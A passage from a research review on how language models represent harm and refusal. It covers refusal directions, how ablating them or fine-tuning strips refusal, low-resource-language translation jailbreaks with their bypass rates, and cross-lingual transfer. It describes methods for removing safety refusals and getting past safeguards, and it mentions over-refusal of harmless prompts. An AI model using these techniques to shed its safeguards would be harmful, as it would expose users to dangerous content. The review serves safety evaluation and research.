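Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, also found several directions, and some of theirs had recognizable meanings. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, fitted a linear map to the change in its hidden states, and split that change into orthogonal components. The largest component predicted whether the model refused. Smaller ones responded to hypothetical framing and role-play, not to harm topics.

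The study could easily have missed distinctions between topics, though. Its training data was built around different types of jailbreak, and its method detects only what fine-tuning changed, so it wouldn't show a distinction the model already made, such as between fraud and hate. Even so, the framing of a request looks like a better candidate for a separate domain than its topic.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared refusal directions for 11 categories. Six concern safety, policy or professional advice. The others include incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless prompts that models refuse by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and for several pairs it was close to zero. The safety categories resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Each direction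 was computed from 32 prompts of each kind, so sampling noise may have lowered the cosines somewhat.

Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together. At the strength used in the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones, so finer differences would have been hard to detect. The wording of the refusals did vary by direction. Directions for categories such as crime and hate speech tended to produce moral objections, while the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

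Removing directions gave a different result. On Gemma, removing a single category's direction eliminated between 0% and 14% of refusals in a mixed test set, but removing a direction computed from all 11 categories eliminated 81%. Simple geometry could explain this. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Any two categories then have a cosine of 0.5, close to the measured values. Removing one category's direction takes away only half of the shared part. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the shared part at full length but shrinks the individual parts, so removing the average takes away 11/12 of the shared part.

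Joad and colleagues report two results that don't fit together. Refusals in the safety categories collapsed when they removed the general safety direction, but in the mixed test, removing the same direction eliminated only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. Their sparse autoencoder results do support a shared core. A small set of features was active for refusals across many categories, while many others were active in only one or a few.

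### Does harm itself divide by topic?

A model could refuse through one mechanism and still represent each kind of harm separately. Topics are easy to tell apart in the hidden states. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) fits a linear classifier to 10,583 harmful prompts in ten categories and gets an average AUC of 0.937 on 982 new ones. AUC is the chance that a random prompt from the category scores higher than a random prompt from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score doesn't show that the model represents the kinds of harm differently, because fraud and weapons prompts also use different words, and a model has to represent the subject of any text, harmful or not.

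Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, compared the harm directions themselves. They fitted a probe for each of the 55 CatQA subcategories on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many dimensions the 55 probe directions fill. Their measure, effective rank, is the smallest *K* for which

(*σ*₁² + … + *σ*ₖ²) / (*σ*₁² + … + *σ*₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

The *σ*s are singular values, which measure how far the set of directions extends along perpendicular axes, ordered from longest to shortest. *K* was 1 in every layer but one, meaning that a single axis accounted for at least 95% of the total, so the 55 probes were nearly parallel in those layers.

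The experiment's design favored this result, which seems to leave little room for separate topics. Each subcategory had only ten prompts, and the harmless comparison prompts were general instructions rather than harmless questions on the same subjects. All 55 probes could therefore rely on whatever separates CatQA questions from ordinary instructions. The probes for tax planning and retirement planning lined up with those for weapons and ransomware, which suggests that they did. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on other datasets, average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65.

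They also removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and fitted a new probe, which still worked well, so one direction per subcategory did not capture the whole signal. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of another model family, finds that harm subcategories share a structured space but don't converge on a single direction. It also cautions that such directions can reflect superficial wording and score misleadingly well on familiar data.

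Park and colleagues avoided the comparison problem with their matched pairs. They measured what remains of each topic's harmfulness direction after taking out general harm:

*r*꜀ = *v*꜀ − (*v*꜀ · *ĝ*) *ĝ*

Here *v*꜀ is the harmfulness direction for category *c*, and *ĝ* is the general harmfulness direction, computed from pairs across all 11 CatQA categories and scaled to length 1. The general part of *v*꜀ is the part that lies along *ĝ*, and the category residual *r*꜀ is what remains after subtracting it. For example, if the direction for fraud is (3, 4) and *ĝ* is (0, 1), the general part is 4 × (0, 1) = (0, 4), and the residual is (3, 0).

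To test whether each residual contained anything besides subject matter, they added it to the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B while the models processed a harmless instruction, and asked the models whether that instruction could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the most answers to yes in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, which include fraud and malware, had little or no effect. By this measure, fraud and malware are mostly general harm applied to a particular subject, while hate and adult content have some harmfulness of their own.

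In a second test, Park and colleagues added the residuals while the models responded to harmless instructions, and counted how many responses became refusals. They then ranked the 11 categories by each effect and compared the rankings between models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Models compared | Ranking by harm judgments | Ranking by refusals |
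|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 are high for models from three different companies. Similar pretraining text could explain them, and so could the prompt pairs, if some categories had more blatant examples. The rankings by refusal are less similar across models. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama, so a developer can't assume that the same kinds of harm lead to refusals in another company's model.

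In Qwen, a residual could strongly affect harm judgments while barely affecting refusals. The hate residual raised the share of harmless instructions that Qwen labeled harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The illegal-activity residual raised harm judgments by just 5.1 points but made Qwen refuse 7.1% of the instructions. These refusal rates reflect only a few refusals, since the test had at most 100 instructions and 1.0% is a single refusal. Park and colleagues also identified refusals by fixed phrases, which would miss unusual wording. The main results held on a second set of 100 instructions.

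### Recognizing harm and refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that harmfulness and refusal can diverge in a model's hidden states. It compared the states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes the markers that chat software adds after the request. For harmful requests that a model went on to answer, the states at the end of the request were close to those of harmful requests it refused. At the end of the input, they were close to those of harmless requests it answered. The states therefore seem to group by harmfulness at the end of the request, and a few tokens later by whether the model will refuse or answer.

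Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. To check that the directions do different things, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if an instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Park and colleagues later adapted this question. When the instruction was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

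A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may work in a fairly shallow way, by bringing out words the model has learned to use in refusals. They also report that harmfulness directions can vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. This would explain why a single refusal direction works across so many different kinds of harm.

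Fine-tuning can make a model comply with almost all harmful requests while its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful instructions with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests, but probes on their late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97. Tian and colleagues fitted new probes after fine-tuning, so the original harmfulness direction may have changed even though the information was still there.

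*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu et al., 2026) removed that doubt for models trained on harmless data. It fitted probes to eight chat models, then applied the frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions. The frozen probes kept an AUC of at least 0.998 at the end of the request in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

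At the end of the input, the gap between harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread within each group, shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusal and 87% in the others. The remaining gap tended to be smaller in versions whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). Cao and colleagues drew their harmful requests from attack benchmarks and their harmless ones from everyday instructions, which are easier to tell apart than matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

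A map based only on states at the end of the request would have shown nothing wrong with any of those 84 models. Mappers should record states at both positions and always measure compliance.

If a model doesn't recognize harm on some topic, the natural fix is to train it on examples from that topic. If it recognizes the harm but answers anyway, more examples may help less than training that strengthens the link between recognition and refusal. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the model's internal directions for harm recognition and refusal, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

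### Training on some topics and testing on others

Chat models usually learn to refuse many topics at once, which could be why a finished model uses a shared mechanism for them. Leaving some topics out of training would test this.

Few published experiments test whether harm topics are separate domains. One is the transfer matrix from Guan and colleagues, which shows strong transfer from toxicity to physical harm, as we would expect if the two shared a mechanism. But the matrix covers only three topics, so it provides little evidence about the others on a typical list of harms.

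Tian and colleagues tested the reverse, how the loss of refusal spreads. They fine-tuned separate copies of a code model on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each, two about code and one general. The general data weakened refusal of malicious-code requests the most, leaving a model that complied with 92% to 98% of them on three benchmarks. The loss of refusal apparently spreads easily across topics, but learning to refuse may not spread as readily, and a general dataset may include some requests close to the test topic.

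In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closest to a careful held-out-topic test, though they removed weights (the model's learned parameters) instead of training refusal. They identified weights that help a model write harmful answers in one category, set them to zero, and measured harmful output in another. They also excluded prompts that belonged to both categories. For example, a test of transfer between malware and privacy violation couldn't include a request for malware that steals personal data.

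For almost all pairs of categories, removing the weights chosen for one substantially reduced harmful output in the other, even with the model's refusals disabled. The removed weights were only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total. In Qwen2.5-14B, the weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with those for trivia questions. The ability to write harmful answers therefore seems partly shared across topics, although it is distinct from the tendency to refuse.

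Orgad and colleagues also found that harmful generation was easier to separate from other abilities in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions. In Olmo 3 7B, the separation grew during post-training, especially after preference training. This fits the suspicion that safety training creates some of the shared structure, so a base model might divide up harm differently. The removal also made the models refuse more harmless questions about personal finance.

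Current models still show some differences between harm topics. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a specialist context such as chemistry can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests related to that specialty.

To test an 11-topic list directly, researchers would take a model without refusal training, train it to refuse harmful requests on ten topics, and test it on the eleventh. They would repeat this for every topic and compare the results with a model trained on all 11 topics using the same total number of examples. With three random seeds, this takes 11 × 3 + 3 = 36 runs. Suppose the model complies with 4% of harmful fraud requests when the training data includes fraud and 6% when it doesn't, while for hate the rates are 5% and 30%. The developer could then replace most of the fraud examples with examples on other topics but would need to keep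 the hate examples.

A smaller version could leave out only hate, adult content, fraud and malware, one at a time, which would take 15 runs. The residuals from Park and colleagues suggest that leaving out hate or adult content should reduce performance on that topic more than leaving out fraud or malware would. If it doesn't, the residuals are a poor guide for dividing training data.

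## Testing whether refusal carries over between languages

Language models learn from much more text in some languages than in others. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) counts a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and puts Swahili at about 0.0095%. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, reports that safety training rarely happens in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones. So in most languages, a model will refuse only if what it learned in English carries over.

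Refusal carries over fairly well to widely used languages, but much less reliably to languages with little available text. Part of the measured gap comes from bad translations and misunderstood requests. Some models also fail more often in English than in Swahili or Bengali.

### From GPT-4 to current models

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated unsafe English prompts into other languages. Translation into low-resource languages raised the rate at which the prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The rate stayed below 15% for high-resource languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Yong and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could produce harmful content in a low-resource language, so its weaker command of these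 languages was not a safeguard.

Deng and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary use as well as attacks. They found that even when users did not intend to attack the model, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource ones. According to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), Shen and colleagues (2024) found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training often improved alignment more in high-resource languages than in others.

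Those experiments used models that are now old, but the gap persists in later ones. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The bypass rate is the percentage of prompts handled safely in English that drew an unsafe answer after translation. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

The test counts only prompts that the model answers safely in English, so a model that is unsafe in every language doesn't appear to have a language problem. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 harmful prompts safely in English, and 40 of those 160 draw an unsafe answer in Yoruba. The bypass rate is 40/160 = 25%. But a model's answers vary between runs. If it had an 80% chance of answering safely on every prompt in every language, 20% of the prompts it answered safely in English would still draw an unsafe answer in Yoruba, even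 though the language made no difference. Rerunning the English prompts gives a baseline for this variation.

These rates are a poor basis for ranking models. Migone conditioned on English safety in three ways, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, although the responses were the same. Failures were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), apparently an earlier account of the same evaluation, reports that the odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Word order had no meaningful effect, which suggests that the amount of training text matters more. The earlier account dates from December 2025, so the ten models are probably at least a year old.

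Newer tests of open models also show a gap between languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated prompts succeeded against Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. Some models avoid harmful answers by refusing too much. GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% to 45% of harmless prompts, while Qwen3.5-27B had few failures on one benchmark without refusing so many harmless prompts.

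Developers' own tests cover few languages. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, describes single-turn safety tests in English only. A year later, the tests for Claude Fable 5.1 covered seven languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 spoken languages. A high average over seven or even 20 languages can hide a serious failure in an untested one.

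### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A high failure rate in Swahili could mean that the model is weak in general, that the test prompts are hard, that Swahili is difficult for all models, or that a few prompts work differently in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues separate these possibilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their version, models are the students, harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response is a right answer:

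P(safe) = *σ*(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Four of the parameters do most of the work:

- *θ* is the model's general safety, which is the same in every language.
- *β* is the prompt's basic difficulty, estimated in English.
- *γ* is the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt.
- *τ* is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, which they call the cross-lingual safety gap.

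The other two parameters are *δ*, which adjusts one model's safety in one language, and *α*, which measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, *γ*, *τ* and *δ* are all zero.

Take a model with *θ* = 1.5 and a prompt with *β* = −1 and *α* = 1. In English, the chance of a safe response is *σ*(2.5), or 92%. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.3, the chance falls to *σ*(2.2), or 90%. If this prompt is also unusually hard in Swahili, with *τ* = 1.2, the chance falls further to *σ*(1.0), or 73%. If the model is also particularly weak in Swahili, with *δ* = −0.5, it falls further to *σ*(0.5), or 62%.

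Any one of *γ*, *δ* and *τ* alone could have produced the whole 30-point drop. Their effects are distinguishable in the data because *γ* affects all models and all prompts in a language, *δ* affects one model on all prompts, and *τ* affects one prompt on all models.

If every Swahili prompt were harder by the same amount, the fit could assign the difference to *γ* or spread it over the *τ* values. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues held *τ* close to zero for 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages, and used a statistical prior that pulls most of the other *τ* values toward zero. The split between *γ* and *τ* therefore depends partly on their own method for selecting anchors, which they describe as imperfect. But the *τ* estimates were stable, with a correlation of 0.904 between estimates from two halves of the data.

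They used MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' benchmark of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, including Chinese, Italian, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 61 configurations from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, many of them the same model at different sampling settings. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and two human evaluators agreed with its safe-or-unsafe labels on 93% to 97% of a sample.

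Repeated sampling matters most for low-resource languages, where developers know least and models more often gave a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Results from asking each question only once will therefore be noisiest in these languages.

In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than the general language penalty could explain. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were often in theft, property crime and weapons, and those in discrimination were smaller. A developer who tests every topic in English, and then tests Javanese with a general mix of prompts, could easily miss a weakness on weapons in Javanese. The topic pattern may not be general, though, because on a second benchmark, XSafety, the largest gaps were in the "unsafe instruction" and "goal hijacking" categories.

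The method also predicts responses in a language left out of the data. With a random fifth of the data held out, its AUC was 0.939, against 0.894 for the best simpler predictor. With a whole language held out, its AUC was 0.875, while predictors based on averages for each language did no better than chance. The fit has no estimates of *γ*, *δ* or *τ* for a held-out language, so it relies on which models are generally safe and which prompts are generally hard. These evidently carry over well among the ten languages.

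With a whole model family held out instead, a simple table of average safety for each prompt in each language did slightly better than the full method, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.834. Results from other companies' models are therefore a useful guide to which combinations of prompt and language a new model will get wrong. A developer can start from those results but still needs to map the new model itself.

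### One safety factor, and models that fail more in English

Before fitting the model, Zhang and colleagues used factor analysis to find how many underlying factors explained the differences in safety between configurations. If models had separate strengths on fraud and on weapons, the analysis should have found several factors of similar size. On MultiJail, the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above the usual threshold of 3 for treating data as having a single factor. On XSafety the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline.

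They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, which fits the single-direction account of refusal. Factor analysis is weaker evidence for this than interventions on hidden states, because it compares models with each other. A company that invests heavily in safety will probably improve its model's refusal of both fraud and weapons requests, even if the model processes the two separately. Including the same model several times at different settings could also strengthen the main factor.

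More surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed more often in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. The Grok configurations had an average failure rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the eight Grok configurations without reasoning, the averages were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

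A model might appear safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's responses for this and found incomprehension in only 2.2% of them. Correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. They also read 300 responses, with their prompts, from the configurations weakest in English. Typically, the English response complied in detail, while the one in the low-resource language was a short refusal.

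The reversal matters less for DeepSeek, whose overall failure rate was about 3%, so any difference between languages was small in absolute terms. Which models show the reversal also depends on the test. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again weakest in English, but they included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The team has no explanation for what inside these models causes the reversal.

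This finding is compatible with the high bypass rates from Migone. Even the smallest of MultiJail's ten languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, have tens of millions of speakers or more, while the list of 78 probably includes many with far less text online. Migone also drops every prompt that a model failed in English, so a model like Grok could have a high bypass rate and still be safer outside English overall. A developer should look at both the bypass rate, which captures failures that English testing would miss, and the overall failure rate in each language, which shows which users face the greater risk.

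### Refusal directions across languages

Behavioral tests can show that a model fails in Yoruba but not whether it has a separate refusal mechanism for Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this with interventions. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages, computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts in one language, and removed it from the hidden states while the model processed harmful prompts in the other languages.

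Before any intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of 572 harmful prompts in English, 56.6% in Yoruba, and at most 7.9% in any other language. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% in English, 82.9% in Yoruba, 25.0% in Japanese, and 29.2% in Korean. Japanese and Korean both have plenty of text online, so the amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain how often the models comply.

Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in every safety-aligned language (one in which the model reliably refuses). Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai had nearly the same effect, with compliance close to or above 90% in most cases. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma's compliance was already 57%, removing the English direction raised it to 87%, which suggests that much of the refusal there depended on that direction.

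Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions for different languages were roughly parallel, but that the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated outside English. Models seem to refuse through the same direction in all these languages, but to fail more in some because harmful prompts in those languages move the hidden state too little along that direction.

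Their three non-English source languages were all safety-aligned, and Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives each language's compliance rate before any intervention and its silhouette score, which measures how well the model's states for harmful and harmless prompts separate. The resource class is a standard scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means the most data and language tools.

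| Language | Resource class | Compliance rate | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Better separation goes with better refusal, although Tajik and Bashkir are in the opposite order on the two measures. Related languages may help. Belarusian is close to Russian, so the model can probably use much of what it has learned from Russian. Tajik is close to Farsi, but people write it in Cyrillic instead of Arabic script, so the model may benefit less from the Farsi it has learned. Script does seem to matter, since the 18-language benchmark *Minionese* finds that models' weakness on transliterated prompts depends on the script. Testing the same sentences in Farsi and Tajik would help separate the effect of script from that of language.

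Raw compliance rates are misleading for measuring transfer here, because a model that already complies with 92% of harmful prompts can't get much worse. Ivanova therefore computes a normalized effect, the share of the remaining room that removing a direction fills:

Δ = (*c*ₐ − *c*ᵦ) / (1 − *c*ᵦ)

Here *c*ᵦ is the compliance rate before removing the direction and *c*ₐ is the rate after. Removing the English direction raised compliance on Tajik prompts from 92.0% to 99.1%. That is only 7.1 points, but

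Δ = (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920) = 0.071 / 0.080 = 0.89

so the English direction accounted for most of the little refusal there was. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance on English prompts from 4.9% to 33.2%, a much bigger change in points, but

Δ = (0.332 − 0.049) / (1 − 0.049) = 0.283 / 0.951 = 0.30

The same calculation on the rest of Ivanova's rates gives a transfer matrix for directions:

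| Direction from | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from English and Belarusian transfer broadly while those from Tajik and Bashkir do not reliably affect refusal in any language, including their own. This last claim fits Bashkir well but is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance on Belarusian prompts from 24.7% to 71.9% (confidence interval 68% to 76%).

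The last two columns also need caution. Because so little room remains on Tajik prompts, a change of one percentage point shifts Δ by about 0.13, compared with 0.01 on English prompts. The −1.30 for Bashkir on itself corresponds to a drop in compliance of about 16 percentage points.

In the matrix, the English direction affects refusal in Tajik far more than the Tajik direction affects refusal in English. One explanation is that the model has a single refusal mechanism that also works in Tajik, but Tajik prompts seldom activate it. A direction computed from those prompts would be mostly noise. Wang and colleagues computed directions only from harmful prompts that the model tended to refuse, and few prompts qualify in a language where it refuses 8% of them. The Tajik direction's small effect on English is therefore weak evidence that Tajik has a separate refusal mechanism.

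Adding the English direction gives some support to this explanation. It cut compliance from 92% to 43% in Tajik, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, so the mechanism is at least partly usable in all three. These rates are for harmful prompts only, so they don't show whether the model would still answer harmless questions in Tajik.

A mapper who compares languages by cosine similarity at a single layer could wrongly conclude that they have nothing in common. In Ivanova's study, the Bashkir and English refusal directions had a cosine of about −0.01 at layer 30, the layer used for the interventions, yet removing the English direction filled 81% of the remaining room on Bashkir prompts. The two directions were more similar around layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, the similarity peaked earlier, around layers 20 to 25.

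These results come from one model and three added languages. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the added languages, so she checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She was least confident in the Bashkir translations.

### How much of the English signal remains

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared the hidden states of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with those on English prompts. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then wrote a second version of each that fitted local culture and ways of speaking. The second versions avoid a weakness of most multilingual tests, which use prompts translated directly from English.

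For each language, the team computed the difference in means between harmful and safe prompts, then measured how much of the English difference was present:

retained signal = (*r*ₑ · *r*ₜ) / (*r*ₑ · *r*ₑ) × 100%

Here *r*ₑ is the English difference and *r*ₜ is the target-language difference. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure depends on the lengths of the two differences as well as the angle between them. For literal translations into Swahili, Llama's figure was 4.73 / 17.32, or 27%. The cosine was 0.46, so the Swahili difference was about 0.59 times as long as the English one (0.27 / 0.46).

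That was the best result by far. Of the 12 combinations of three models and four languages, 11 retained less than 10% of the English signal for literal translations, and six had negative values. Swahili was negative in Mistral and Qwen2.5, so transfer depends on the model as well as the language.

The team concludes that there is no universal representation of harm across these languages, but the measurements only suggest this. They come mainly from one layer, and as the Bashkir case shows, directions at right angles in one layer can still involve the same refusal mechanism. The team also reports that badly split words, especially in Amharic, probably distort the hidden states. Because the team made no interventions, it can't show what would happen if a model received the English refusal signal while processing Twi.

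The paper also concludes that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. Part of the evidence is that literal and culturally adapted prompts in the same language had almost identical difference vectors, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. But the team subtracted the same safe-prompt average from both, so anything unusual about those safe prompts would make the two vectors similar. High similarity between two sets of harmful prompts also doesn't show that the model recognizes either set as harmful.

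Better evidence is a Mistral response in fluent Swahili that complied with a harmful request, which the model clearly understood. Native speakers found different kinds of failures in other models. AfriqueQwen copied its Twi prompts or added Bible verses to its answers, and Qwen2.5 produced corrupted Amharic script.

Cultural adaptation had no consistent effect on either the hidden states or refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports similarly mixed results for behavior. Localized prompts caused more failures than translated ones in every language shown for one small Apertus model, but fewer in most languages for the other models. Adapted prompts are still worth testing because people write that way.

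### Four causes of an unsafe answer

When a model refuses a request in English but not in another language, there are four likely causes. The translation may have changed the request. The model may have misunderstood it. The model may have understood the request but not recognized the harm, or recognized the harm and answered anyway. Only the last two are failures of safety training.

| Cause | Measurement that identifies it |
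|---|---|
| Bad translation | A native speaker compares the prompt's meaning, and how harmful it sounds, with the English |
| Request misunderstood | The model restates the request in English, or a native speaker judges whether the response addresses it |
| Harm not recognized | A probe fitted in that language can't separate understood harmful prompts from their harmless twins |
| Harm recognized but not refused | The probe separates them, but the model's state just before it answers resembles its state for requests it accepts |

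Checking for these in order makes sense because each test assumes that the prompt passed the earlier ones. Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful prompts in English but none of them in Swahili. Native speakers find that ten are mistranslated. When asked to restate the other 90 in English, the model gets 20 wrong. A Swahili probe identifies 45 of the remaining 70 as harmful. The model therefore recognized the harm but didn't refuse in 45 cases, and failed to recognize the harm in 25. The other 30 cases mostly reflect the translation or the model's command of Swahili.

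Translation errors matter more for individual prompts than for averages. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. But they found six severe mistranslations among the 50 largest gaps, where chance would predict about two. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers rated 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems in 11%, although the dataset's makers had presented the translations as native work.

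A correct translation can still change how harmful a request seems. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated prompts that showed very large gaps between languages. In 12 of them, the speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution or wording that sounded less threatening in their language.

These results come from languages with fairly good translation tools. Translation is a more serious problem for the much smaller languages in Migone's study. Migone reports that degenerated translations confound the ranking of languages by bypass risk. Differences between models remained significant after every control, which makes sense because all the models received the same translations.

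Misunderstanding a prompt can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. If a test counts harmful content, a confused model looks safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on the model Aya 101 was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The model had understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts, so the lower rate didn't indicate better safety. Attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded more often in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%).

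A model rarely refuses a prompt it can't interpret, so it can look unsafe on a test that counts refusals. This probably explains part of the large difference between two results for Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues counted every response that wasn't a refusal as compliance and found a rate of 82.9% in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) counted responses that a classifier labeled unsafe. It found none for 75 English prompts and five to eight per 75 prompts (at most 10.7%) in each of five other languages, including Yoruba. The prompts, translation system and classifier also differed, and no Yoruba speaker checked the second result. Still, such a wide gap suggests that many of the non-refusals contained nothing harmful.

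Ivanova's compliance rates need the same caution, since they also count every response that isn't a refusal as compliance. In Belarusian, 24% of responses counted as compliance but only 16% as successful attacks. In Tajik and Bashkir, some of the roughly 90% compliance could be confusion.

Finer labels for responses would help. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates fully and partly harmful answers from generic answers, answers to the wrong task and garbled text. Its results also show that the judge can make errors. For 163 answers to Igbo requests, harm labels made with and without translation agreed only 72.4% of the time. Many studies, including Wang and colleagues', translate responses into English before grading them, so translation can distort both the question and the grade. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a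 test in 28 languages in which model judges had trouble with harm that depends on context.

The last two causes are the hardest to tell apart. The low silhouette scores in Tajik and Bashkir suggest that the model doesn't recognize harm well in those languages. But a silhouette score can be low because prompts are widely scattered, even when a straight boundary would separate the harmful ones perfectly. A probe trained on English can also give misleading results. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, an English probe classified Swahili prompts in Mistral as unsafe with fairly high confidence, even though the Swahili and English directions pointed slightly away from each other.

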